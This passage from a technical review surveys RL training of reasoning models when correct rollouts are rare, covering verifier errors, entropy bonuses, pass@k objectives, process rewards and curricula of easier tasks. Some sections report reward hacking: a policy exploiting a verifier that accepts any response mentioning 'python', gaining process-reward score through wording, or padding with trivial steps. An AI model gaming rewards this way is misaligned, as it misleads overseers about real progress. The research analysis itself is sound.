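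With $N = 8$, the two formulas give a reward difference between responses at the 99th and 90th percentiles of 0.67 for best-against-random pairs and 16.8 for best-against-worst pairs. Pairing the best response with a random one therefore gives the reward model little information about differences among the best answers. This matters on hard problems, where the correct answers are all at the very top of the ranking.

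These formulas are exact only when the chosen and rejected responses come from separate batches. In practice both come from the same batch, so the chosen response is always the better one, and a model with no limit on its scores could widen the gap between their scores forever. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, if the rewards are bounded, the learned reward approaches the separate-batch version as $N$ grows.

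A larger $N$ widens every reward difference roughly in proportion, which makes the order easier to learn. But at large $N$, best-against-worst pairs almost always compare the very top with the very bottom, so the reward model is trained on few comparisons in between.

The resulting advice is to use a large $N$ when labelled pairs are scarce, and a smaller $N$ with more pairs when labels are easy to get. On prompts from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$, but the smaller $N$ needed only half as many responses. In a synthetic test with 131,072 pairs, $N = 2$ beat $N = 8$ by up to ten points, but no such advantage for the smaller $N$ appeared on the real data.

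The case for large $N$ is weaker if people do the judging. Pukdee and colleagues estimate that finding the best response takes about $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. A tournament among 64 responses has six rounds but needs 63 comparisons.

They also advise choosing a source that gives many responses between the two kinds a reward model must tell apart, which in reasoning tasks are correct solutions and plausible near-misses. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, adding more top-scoring responses made the reward model less accurate at separating correct solutions from the highest-scoring wrong ones. On a hard problem, nearly all the responses may be plainly bad. Few would then lie between a near-miss and a correct solution, and a stronger model or some filtering would have to supply them. The study evaluates only reward models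 and doesn't test whether its advice produces better policies.

### Updating on a high-contrast subset

A similar method in reinforcement learning generates many rollouts but updates the policy on only a few. In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) use this method because hardware handles generation more efficiently than updates. A graphics processor can generate many rollouts in parallel, and they measured a 21-fold drop in time per token as the batch grew from 8 to 512. Updates need far more memory, and theirs ran out of memory beyond 32 rollouts per processor.

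The method generates $n$ rollouts for a prompt and keeps the subset of $m$ whose rewards have the largest variance. The best subset always combines some of the highest rewards with some of the lowest, so the program only has to sort the rewards and try each split. For rewards of 0 and 1, it keeps half successes and half failures if there are enough of both. If successes are scarce, it keeps all of them and fills the remaining places with failures. GRPO then computes the advantages within the subset.

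Xu and colleagues tested this on models with three to seven billion parameters, mostly keeping a quarter of the rollouts. The method matched ordinary GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster. It also beat both keeping only the highest-reward rollouts and choosing rollouts at random. With 16 rollouts kept per update, the best group size was about 64. Results worsened beyond 128 because generation slowed and the extra rollouts added little variety.

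The advantage depends on generation being fast. These runs capped sequences at 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, but hard problems can need 16,000 or more. Generation then takes up much more of the total time, so a shorter update saves little.

On a hard problem, sampling a larger group helps more than selecting from it, because a larger group is more likely to contain a success. If exactly one of 64 rollouts succeeds and the trainer keeps it along with 15 failures, its advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or 3.9, instead of the 7.9 it would have in the full group. Its contribution to the update still nearly doubles, because the update averages over 16 rollouts instead of 64. But the trainer still has only one success to learn from, and the choice of failures is arbitrary because they all have the same reward. If all 64 rollouts fail, any 16 the trainer keeps will also have equal rewards, so selection provides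 no contrast.

### Pairs made of two failures

When every answer in a batch is wrong but the scores differ, the best and worst samples are both failures, and whether training on the pair helps depends on what the score measures. Suppose the correct answer to a counting problem is 412. One attempt sets up the right recurrence but makes an arithmetic slip and gets 290, and another is a guess of 410. A score based on numerical distance ranks the guess higher, whereas one based on progress towards a solution favours the attempt with the recurrence, which is closer to something the policy could learn to finish.

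Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, trained models on such pairs. They had models rank wrong answers using several methods, including agreement among repeated samples, token probabilities and a judge model. Across seven models and eight datasets, the rankings were up to 20.9% better than random guessing. Preference training on them made answers less wrong and sometimes correct. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) also finds that a weak chosen response can be enough, and it describes gains from these pairs on knowledge puzzles and biography writing. A biography with fewer false statements is plainly better, but one failed proof can look more polished than another without being any closer to a valid proof.

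Choosing the samples with the highest and lowest scores also selects for the scorer's errors. If 64 failures are all equally far from a solution and their scores differ only by random error, the expected gap between the best and worst scores is still 4.69 standard deviations. If real quality and random error are both normally distributed and contribute equally to the variance, half the expected gap is noise, however many samples are drawn. A scorer meant for hard tasks therefore needs to be tested on failures, because one that separates correct answers from wrong ones well may still be unable to rank the wrong ones.

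### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

Heavy sampling also gives a verifier more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a policy solves a problem with probability 0.001, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 rollouts, the verifier accepts all 100 correct answers and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones, so only 9.1% of the accepted answers are correct.

| Success rate | Correct share if 1% of wrong answers pass | If 0.1% pass |
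|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| 0.01 | 50.3% | 91.0% |
| 0.001 | 9.1% | 50.0% |

The same verifier can therefore be adequate for ordinary problems and nearly useless for hard ones. At a success rate of 0.001, it would have to accept no more than about one in 9,000 wrong answers for 90% of the accepted answers to be correct. Drawing more samples doesn't change the expected ratio of correct to wrong answers among those accepted. A batch of 64 has a 47% chance of containing at least one false acceptance and a 6% chance of containing a real success. A pair built from such a batch will usually have a wrong answer as the chosen response, and in GRPO a lone false acceptance gets the same advantage as a lone success, 7.9.

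Error rates vary widely between kinds of verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a test on mathematics problems in which a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones. A language model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on the same benchmark. If only one answer in 1,000 were correct, about one in 400 of the answers that verifier accepted would be correct. Rule-based checkers can also fail systematically. One accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Test suites for code tend to be too lenient. On 28.5% of sampled software-repair tasks, a program that kept revising its attempts found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect.

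Random false acceptances do less damage than the 9% figure suggests if the trainer can average over many rollouts. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and has the same 1% chance of accepting any wrong one. The expected reward is then 1 for a correct answer and 0.01 for a wrong one. Subtracting the group's average removes the 0.01 common to both, leaving an expected signal 99% as large as a perfect verifier would give. More generally, the signal scales with $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, where $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ is the share of correct answers it rejects. But individual updates are much noisier, and a hard problem provides few correct answers to average over. DPO on a fixed set of pairs draws no new samples that could correct a bad label.

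*Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this scaling by adding random errors to the test results for Python problems while training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO. Gupta and Joshi report that pass@1 was 20.8% with clean rewards. When the errors reduced the signal to 30% of full strength, pass@1 was 16.0% if most errors were false rejections and 14.6% if most were false acceptances. The model learned nothing when the signal was zero, and its performance collapsed when the signal was negative.

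Verifier errors are more dangerous when the policy can learn to trigger them. In a controlled arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", and pass@1 fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. GRPO makes whatever the verifier accepts more likely, so a trick that works even occasionally can become common. Hard problems are especially vulnerable because the policy produces almost no real solutions for GRPO to reinforce instead.

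False rejections also do more harm on hard problems, where each success takes many samples to find. In one study in the survey, a verifier working without a reference answer rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. Losing half the successes doubles the number of rollouts needed for each accepted one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) proposes recovering them by having a language model recheck answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. But at a success rate of 0.001, nearly all the rechecked answers are wrong, so mistakenly accepting even 1% of them would add about ten false acceptances for each correct answer in the batch.

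Requiring two verifiers to agree works better in theory. If each passes 1% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, only one wrong answer in 10,000 passes both, and the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 9% to 91%. But judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges provided only about two independent votes.

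### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct answer reached by a bad argument counts as a false acceptance if the goal is valid reasoning. The problem grows as real solutions become rarer. Answers in the AIME competition are integers from 0 to 999, so a policy that ends each failed attempt with a random integer in that range will be right in one of every 1,000 such attempts on average. A measured success rate of 0.001 could therefore be entirely luck. On questions with four answer choices, guessing alone gives a success rate of 25%.

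Real guesses are rarely uniform. A model might guess small numbers, or numbers that appear in the question, more often than others, and some wrong methods reliably give the right answer to a particular problem. After training on such a success, the policy may repeat the answer on that problem more often without getting better at other problems, and the resulting rise in reward will look like progress.

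A scorer that checks each step could catch some of these cases and rank failures by how far their valid reasoning goes. But in one experiment in the survey, a policy trained with GRPO against such a scorer lost 43% of its apparent gain when the researchers rephrased its responses, which means that much of the reward had come from wording. Selecting the highest-scoring response among hundreds would favour the same wording.

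## Changing the reward when every attempt fails

If every attempt fails, selecting among rollouts cannot help. A trainer with no solutions, hints or easier problems can still update the model by scoring something other than the final answer. Researchers have tried rewarding varied attempts, rewarding steps that make success more likely, and penalising some failures more than others.

### Entropy bonuses and looser clipping

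At each position in a response, the policy assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The *entropy* of that distribution measures how undecided the policy is:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\log \pi(v).$$

If one token is certain, $H$ is zero. If two tokens are equally likely, $H$ is 0.69 and $e^H$ is 2, so $e^H$ gives the effective number of choices. An *entropy bonus* adds a multiple of $H$ to the training objective, which pushes the policy to spread its probability more widely. The bonus doesn't depend on the outcome reward, so it still affects training when every attempt in a group fails. But it rewards an unusual choice of word as much as a new approach to the problem.

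Developers usually add an entropy bonus because entropy tends to fall during training. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the fall comes mainly from tokens with positive advantages. Hard problems produce very few such tokens, so they may cause little of the fall that the bonus is meant to counter.

Looser clipping is a less direct way to encourage variety. When a trainer makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, GRPO compares each token's current probability with its probability at the time of sampling. With a typical clipping limit of 0.2, a token in a successful rollout stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%. A token can therefore rise from 0.5 to about 0.6, but only from 0.01 to about 0.012. DAPO raised the upper limit so that rare tokens in successful rollouts could gain more, but this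 doesn't help when every rollout in a group fails.

Qu and colleagues tested both changes on their hard set, the problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Plain training eventually earned some reward on about 6% of them. Adding an entropy bonus and a penalty for moving away from the original model barely changed the share of problems with no success in eight attempts. Entropy rose out of control early in that run, and the model never recovered. A higher clipping limit also increased entropy but did not make meaningfully more problems solvable.

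They attribute the rise in entropy to the rarity of successes. A successful rollout on a hard problem contains tokens to which the policy assigned low probability, and one or two updates are not enough to make the policy reproduce it. The updates do raise the probability of some of those tokens, often words such as "wait" or "maybe" that signal a change of direction and can be followed by almost anything. The policy then assigns less probability to what it used to generate without having learned the new solution, and each further update makes this worse.

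The 6% figure, measured at a limit of 16,000 tokens, understates what plain training achieved. When Qu and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens per attempt, training on the hard set alone raised pass@1 from 0.57% to 13.55% and pass@16 from 7.42% to 32.89%. Plain training therefore enabled the model to solve many of these problems, but the bonus and the looser clipping did not increase that number.

### Varying the model instead of its word choices

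Raising the sampling *temperature* also produces more varied rollouts, because it flattens the policy's distribution. At a temperature of 2, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. The more likely token stays more likely, however high the temperature. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the temperature for each prompt based on that prompt's history, to recover signal from prompts whose rollouts no longer differ in reward. It reports better average and majority-vote scores on mathematics benchmarks.

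Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, tested whether an entropy bonus, a temperature that rises when entropy collapses, and a penalty on the tokens that reduce entropy most find successes that GRPO misses. They called a prompt rescued if a method produced at least one correct rollout where GRPO produced none, and lost in the opposite case. None of the three methods rescued more prompts than it lost. The higher temperature produced many rollouts with no readable answer, while the entropy bonus produced well-formed answers that were mostly wrong.

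Their alternative adds random noise to the model's parameters, which can change which token ranks first. The best version draws 16 rollouts per prompt from four slightly different copies of the model and computes the advantages across all 16. It rescued more prompts than it lost throughout training. Average scores on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 43.0% with GRPO to 44.0% on Olmo 3 7B, and from 45.4% to 46.9% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training took about 1.5 times as long, and it collapsed completely when there was too much noise. Both models already averaged above 30% on these benchmarks before reinforcement learning, so the results don't show whether noise helps on problems like those in Qu and colleagues' hard set.

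### Optimising pass@k

A trainer can also make pass@k the objective, so that further successes on a problem matter less than the first. The gradient, which gives the direction of the update to the parameters $\theta$, has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta p, \qquad \nabla_\theta p = p\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \mid y \text{ is correct}\right].$$

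The method's benefit comes from the factor $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, which shifts training effort towards problems the policy rarely solves. With $k = 8$, the update is about 7.5 times as strong as under the ordinary objective for a problem with $p = 0.01$, but only a sixteenth as strong for a problem with $p = 0.5$.

But $\nabla_\theta p$ contains a factor of $p$, because the policy can learn only from correct responses that it can produce. At $p = 0$, pass@k would rise steeply with $p$, but the trainer can change $p$ only by adjusting the parameters $\theta$, and $\nabla_\theta p$ is zero there. The gradient of pass@k with respect to $\theta$ is therefore also zero.

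The same thing happens in a finite group. In the version that Qu and colleagues used, a group of $n$ rollouts with $c$ successes gives each correct rollout a weight of $k/n$. Each wrong rollout gets

$$\frac{k}{n}\left[1 - \binom{n-1-c}{k-1}\bigg/\binom{n-1}{k-1}\right].$$

The term in brackets is the chance that $k-1$ of the other rollouts, picked at random, include a success. If $c = 0$, this term is zero and so is every weight.

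On the hard set, raising $k$ consistently lowered both the average reward and the share of problems solved in eight attempts. Qu and colleagues attribute this partly to the credit that wrong rollouts receive, which shrinks the gap between right and wrong. For a group of eight, the formula gives these gaps:

| Successes in the group | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no update | no update | no update |
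| 1 | 0.125 | 0.286 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.143 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.014 | 0 |

With $k = 4$, the gap in weight between a lone success and the failures is larger than under the ordinary objective, as long as the trainer does not divide by the standard deviation. The gap shrinks quickly as successes accumulate, so training does less to turn an occasional solution into a reliable one. With $k$ equal to the group size, one success gives every rollout the same weight, and subtracting the mean reduces all the weights to zero.

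Results are better when the model succeeds occasionally. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, score each response by how much it is expected to improve on the best of $K-1$ others. For rewards of 0 and 1, a correct response scores $(1-p)^{K-1}$ on average, where $p$ is the probability that a response is correct, and a wrong one scores zero. They subtract a baseline that makes the advantages in each group sum to zero, which an earlier pass@k method did not do. On five mathematics benchmarks, this raised average pass@256 over the earlier method by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They also report consistent improvements over GRPO. These benchmarks include many problems that the models already solve sometimes, so the gains do not contradict the failure on the hard set.

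### Rewarding partial progress

VinePPO, a variant of PPO, tries to tell a solution that fails on its last line from one that fails on its first. It pauses a rollout at several points and samples fresh continuations from each. Let $s_t$ be the prompt plus the first $t$ steps, and let $V(s_t)$ be the probability that the policy reaches a correct answer from there. With $m$ continuations whose rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_m$, the estimates are

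$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_j, \qquad \hat A_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

If three of eight continuations from before a step succeed and six of eight from after it succeed, the step has an advantage of +0.375. This can reward a good opening even when the original rollout later fails. If no continuation from either point succeeds, the advantage is $0 - 0 = 0$.

More continuations will not help if the problem is truly out of reach. The value before a step is an average of the values after it, weighted by how likely the policy is to take each step:

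$$V(s_t) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\,V(s_t, a).$$

Values cannot be negative, so if the average is zero, every term in it is zero. A problem with $p = 0$ therefore has zero value at every point the policy can reach, and every step has zero advantage.

When $p$ is small but positive, the same equation limits what branching can achieve. Averaged over the policy's own rollouts, a continuation from partway through succeeds with probability $p$, the same as a fresh attempt. Suppose a trainer takes 64 rollouts, divides each into 20 steps and samples eight continuations from each step. At $p = 0.001$, those 10,240 continuations produce about ten successes on average, as many as 10,240 fresh attempts would. The continuations are shorter than full attempts, and the successes cluster after the steps that helped, so they carry more information than ten scattered successes would.

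Progress rewards, which Setlur and colleagues proposed in 2024, use the same difference in value but measure it with a separate policy called a prover. A step earns a bonus if it makes the prover more likely to finish correctly. If the prover is the best of $K$ attempts by the original policy, its value at any point is $1 - (1 - V)^K$, which is also zero when $V$ is zero. A stronger model used as the prover could finish solutions that the policy cannot, but this relies on help from outside the policy. The prover also mustn't be too strong, because one that succeeds from every point gives every step the same value. On a small graph-search task that the starting model never solved, several methods of these kinds produced no learning.

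A *process reward model* scores individual steps and doesn't need a successful continuation on the current problem. Developers train it on human labels or on the success rates of continuations on other problems. If it learned from easier algebra problems that a certain substitution is sound, it could reward that substitution in a problem that no rollout solves, so that failed attempts at the same problem receive different scores.

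The scoring model is trained on problems unlike the ones where its scores are needed. If the labels come from continuations, every step on a hard problem is labelled zero, so the model may learn to recognise hard problems and give all their steps low scores. Human labels have a different weakness, because a step can be true without helping to solve the problem. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a policy can increase its reward by adding safe, trivial steps. Rewarding the change in score removes that incentive, because the changes over a rollout add up to the last score minus the first. The policy can still find wording that raises the last score without improving the argument, as in the rephrasing experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe.

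### Learning from the failures themselves

A trainer can also make failed attempts less likely, even with no success to reinforce. How much this helps depends on how concentrated the policy's failures are. Suppose the policy gives one wrong solution 50% of the time and the correct solution 0.1% of the time. Halving the probability of the wrong solution and distributing the freed probability proportionally among all other solutions raises the correct one to 0.15%. If the wrong solution had a probability of only 1%, halving it would raise the correct one to just 0.1005%. Penalties can therefore help when the policy repeats a mistake, but they do little when it fails in a different way each time.

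Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, vary the penalty from token to token. Their method, RL-ZVP, uses ordinary GRPO for mixed groups. In an all-wrong group, token $t$ of a response gets the advantage

$$A_t = -\alpha\left(\max_k H_k - H_t\right),$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy at that position, the maximum is over the whole response, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. If the highest entropy in a response is 2.0, a token chosen at an entropy of 0.1 gets $-1.9\alpha$ and one chosen at 1.8 gets $-0.2\alpha$. High-entropy tokens often mark the points where one line of reasoning branches into several, and the lighter penalty leaves those branches available for later attempts. In an all-correct group, each token gets $+\alpha H_t$.

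With eight responses per question, RL-ZVP's average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks was 2.84 points higher than GRPO's on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 5.15 points higher on Qwen3-8B-Base. Its Pass@8 was higher by 4.62 and 3.95 points, respectively. On most benchmarks, it beat two methods that discard uniform groups, even when those methods used three to five times as many rollouts. These gains combine the effect of penalising all-wrong groups with that of rewarding all-correct ones, which become common late in training, so they don't measure how much the model learned from failure alone.

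Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked for signs that a failed problem was close to being solved. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 1,024 problems from DAPO-MATH-17K for ten consecutive steps, with eight rollouts per problem at each step. They found the step at which the most problems went from unsolved to solved, then restarted training from that point twice with the same model, optimizer state and data order. Only the random sampling of rollouts differed between the two runs.

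Failures on problems that the model soon solved had more of their uncertainty near the beginning. Zhu and colleagues measure this with a ratio $d$, the average of $e^{H}$ over the first 20% of a response divided by its average over the whole response. Their training method, NAPO, leaves groups with a success to GRPO. In an all-wrong group, it gives rollout $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = -\frac{d_i - \min_j d_j}{\max_j d_j - \min_j d_j + \epsilon},$$

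where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Three failures with ratios of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 get advantages of about 0, −0.4 and −1. The formula stretches the ratios over the full range from 0 to −1 even if they are nearly equal, so it can turn small random differences into large penalties.

The heaviest penalties go to the failures that look closest to success. Zhu and colleagues argue that a penalty changes little where the policy is confident, because the gradient there is close to zero, but can redirect the policy where several continuations are still plausible. However, their theory concerns the total entropy of a response, while $d$ measures only the share that comes early, so a response with little entropy overall can still have a high $d$.

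Comparing the two replays gives the idea little support. With 64 rollouts per problem, the replay with more early uncertainty gained an average of 120 newly solved training problems, against about 118 in the other. But it also lost 116 previously solved problems, against about 103, so its net gain was four problems, compared with 15 for the replay that was supposed to be worse. Comparing failures within a batch gives more direct evidence. In a separate test on programming problems, when one problem was about to be solved and another wasn't, a similar measure ranked the first higher 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

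In full training runs, NAPO improved on GRPO at 256 attempts per problem on three of four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Untrained, pass@256 | GRPO | NAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| Math-Beyond | 39.8% | 33.7% | 35.9% |

The gains of 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 on AIME 2025 amount to only three and two problems, since each exam has 30. On Math-Beyond, a benchmark designed to test whether training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, the untrained model solved more problems than either trained model. Pass@1 on AIME 2025 was slightly lower with NAPO (12.2%) than with GRPO (13.5%).

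Zhu and colleagues also tried giving every failure in an all-wrong group the same advantage of −0.1. This produced a pass@256 that was 17.5 points below NAPO's on AIME 2024 and 8.3 points below on AIME 2025, but only 0.4 points below on Math-Beyond. A uniform penalty of −1 did even worse on all three. Yet the same model had benefited from a uniform −1 when it trained on unsolved MATH problems in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. The choice of problems may explain the difference. The results don't settle this, because Zhu and colleagues did not repeat the training and averaged the −0.1 comparison over four evaluations of the same trained models.

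NAPO and RL-ZVP also treat uncertainty in opposite ways. RL-ZVP gives the smallest penalties to the most uncertain tokens within a failed response, whereas NAPO gives the largest penalties to the failed responses with the most early uncertainty. Both rules could help, since one compares tokens and the other compares whole responses, but their success makes it harder to believe that either explanation is complete.

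When Zhu and colleagues applied an unadjusted NAPO to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, pass@256 rose from 33.3% to 37.8% on AIME 2024 but fell from 20.0% to 13.3% on AIME 2025. They warn that early uncertainty may not identify useful failures when a model rarely comes near a correct solution, which is usual on the hardest problems.

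## Adding easier tasks

A model that never gets a reward on one task may still get one on an easier task that needs the same skill. If training on the easier task improves that skill, the model may begin to succeed on the original task, and ordinary reinforcement learning can then continue. This method changes only the set of problems and keeps the same reward and training algorithm.

Improving a shared skill can have a large effect on a long task. Suppose a problem takes ten steps of the same kind, an easier version takes five, and the model gets each step right 40% of the time. It solves the easier version in about 1% of attempts and the full problem in about 0.01%. If training on the easier version raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the success rate on the full problem rises to about 60%, although the model has never trained on it. But if the full problem also needs an idea that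 the model produces once in 10,000 attempts, and the easier version doesn't need it, the success rate on the full problem after the same training is only about 0.006%.

### Searching a star graph

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this approach on a puzzle with adjustable difficulty, finding a path in a star graph. A star graph has several separate branches extending from a central node. The prompt lists the graph's connections and names the centre and the tip of one branch, and the model must write out the path between them. If the connections are 81–252, 97–124, 285–182, 97–285, 97–81 and 124–199, the path from 97 to 252 is 97, 81, 252. This example has degree three (three branches) and length three (three nodes on each path, counting the centre). The target task had degree ten and length ten, so each prompt listed 90 connections.

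Prakash and Buvanesh trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the target task with four methods, using five rollouts per prompt. They tried GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, VinePPO, progress rewards, and an objective that rewards at least one success among $N$ attempts. None of the four runs earned any reward. VinePPO and progress rewards need extra continuations, which made each update, and therefore each run, take about five times as long. On graphs of degree three and length three, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%, all four methods learned the task, so the failures are unlikely to be due to a faulty implementation.

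Prakash and Buvanesh also tried to make progress rewards work by using provers that could already solve some of the target graphs. With these provers, 50–60% of steps had a nonzero advantage, but the policy still solved nothing and often filled its responses with repeated characters. They suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the policy for their scores to be useful.

The best-of-$N$ objective failed even on graphs of degree five and length five, which GRPO could learn. Prakash and Buvanesh attribute this to the large weights the objective gives to failures when the policy usually fails. But by their formula, the weight on a failure for $N = 8$ is between 7 and 8 at any failure rate, before they cap it at 3. A more likely cause is that the policy had almost no successes to offset the constant pressure against its own responses.

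GRPO succeeded once the training data included, along with the target graphs, an equal number of smaller graphs of degree five and length five. The model then solved about 85% of the target graphs. A model trained only on the smaller graphs solved about 65% of the target graphs, so a model could learn most of the skill needed for the target task from the easier one.

### Easier graphs that did not help

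Other easy graphs did not help. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed the target task with graphs of degree two and length five, the training reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model learned the easy half of the data and none of the target half. In its reasoning, the model often checked two branches and then answered, which works only if there are two branches. Mixing in graphs of degree five and length two also produced a reward of about 0.5. In those graphs the destination is directly connected to the centre, so the model could look up the answer in the list and never had to return from a wrong branch.

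The model did learn the target task from an equal mixture of all four kinds of graph, reaching a training reward of 1.0, even though the two unhelpful kinds made up half of the mixture. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore recommend adding every easier version available, since it is hard to know in advance which one will teach the right behaviour.

In a post about the work, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) caution that they tested only graph search. This is a favourable case for adding easier tasks, because a model can solve star graphs of every size the same way, by following a branch to its tip and returning to the centre if it is the wrong one. Competition mathematics problems rarely have smaller versions that can be solved the same way.

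### Easy and hard mathematics problems together

Qu and colleagues found the opposite on mathematics. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each, with and without easier problems that it solved about 30% of the time. The table gives the results, including those on two competitions that were not part of the training data.

| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
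|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57% | 7.42% | 48.13% | 29.06% |
| 256 hard | 13.55% | 32.89% | 49.58% | 31.04% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.22% | 23.81% | 57.19% | 37.19% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.24% | 25.12% | 61.88% | 37.03% |

Adding easy problems sped up progress on the hard set at first, but pass@32 then levelled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved. Problems with a success rate of about 60% helped even less than those at 30%.

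Dilution may explain some of the loss, because hard problems make up only a fifth of the largest mixture and so receive about a fifth of the rollouts in an average batch. But dilution alone would only slow progress, whereas Qu and colleagues observed a plateau.

To study the cause, they trained the model on just two problems, one easy and one hard. When trained on the hard problem alone, the model often got zero reward until it solved the problem by chance, and then it learned quickly. They then added one of two easy problems of similar difficulty, chosen using a score for how closely their wording resembled the hard problem's. With the unrelated easy problem, the model soon mastered the easy problem but took far longer to learn the hard one than when it trained on the hard one alone.

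Adding the related problem worked better than adding the unrelated one, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it helped compared with training on the hard problem alone. The main text reports slightly faster learning, while a figure caption reports that learning took many more steps.

Qu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to *ray interference*, a tendency of on-policy training to keep improving where it already earns rewards at the expense of tasks where it doesn't. Let $p_E$ and $p_H$ be the success rates on an easy and a hard problem. A small update of size $\eta$ that aims to raise their sum changes the hard problem's success rate by approximately

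$$\Delta \log p_H \approx \eta\left(p_H\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \log p_H\rVert^2 + \nabla_\theta \log p_H \cdot \nabla_\theta p_E\right).$$

The part multiplied by $p_H$ is what the model learns from the hard problem, and it is nearly zero when successes are rare. The dot product is the effect of training on the easy problem on performance on the hard one. It is positive if the changes that help with the easy problem also help with the hard one, and negative if they make the model worse at it.

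Suppose training raises the success rate on the easy problem from 30% to 99%, which multiplies the odds of success by 231. A side effect one-fifth as large in log-odds would multiply or divide the odds on the hard problem by about three. If the hard problem started at $p = 0.001$, the average wait for a success would fall from 1,000 rollouts to about 340 if the side effect helped, or rise to about 3,000 if it hurt. Once the model solves the easy problem every time, that problem stops producing updates, but any harm from earlier updates remains.

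### Do the findings conflict?

The results are compatible if the easier tasks differed mainly in how much of the skill needed for the target task they required. The small graphs required the model to search several branches and backtrack, as the large ones did. The graphs that failed to help could also be described as smaller versions of the target, but the model could solve them with a shortcut. Similarly, an arbitrary mathematics problem with a 30% success rate may not involve any of the steps needed for a particular hard problem. Text similarity is a crude test of shared skill, since two questions about triangles can require entirely different ideas.

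Some evidence also suggests that the shared skill need not involve the same subject. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a 7B model whose fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used only constraint puzzles. Its pass@32 on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems, rose from 16% to 36%. The gain covers both stages of training, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Training on one subject can also interfere with another. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that training on conversation and mathematics in sequence made models forget the earlier skill and limited how well they learned the later one, especially when mathematics came first.

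A shared skill does not fully explain why easier tasks help, because they can help even when nobody has matched them to the hard ones. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) collected MATH problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, trained on half of them and tested on the other half. Training on the hard problems alone gave a pass@32 of 9.6%. Adding the 6,750 problems of the ordinary MATH training set raised this by about 12 percentage points, and adding just 128 random problems from the benchmark data worked about as well.

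The effect of adding easy problems may depend partly on how much the model can learn without them. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, the model was already learning from the hard problems, and the easy ones competed with that training. But with hard problems alone, the Llama model reached a pass@1 of only 0.5% and the graph-search model stayed at zero, so there was little progress for easy problems to disrupt.

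The results also depend on the choice of test problems. Qu and colleagues measured success on the hard problems they trained on, while Sundaram and colleagues used new ones. Even in Qu and colleagues' results, adding easy problems improved pass@1 on both competitions, though pass@16 on HMMT fell from 63.8% to 60.1% with the largest mixture. Easy problems may therefore make a model better at mathematics in general while slowing its progress on particular hard problems. Of the experiments here, only the one with two problems varied relatedness while keeping difficulty similar, and it is too small to settle the question.

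### Finding easier problems in existing data

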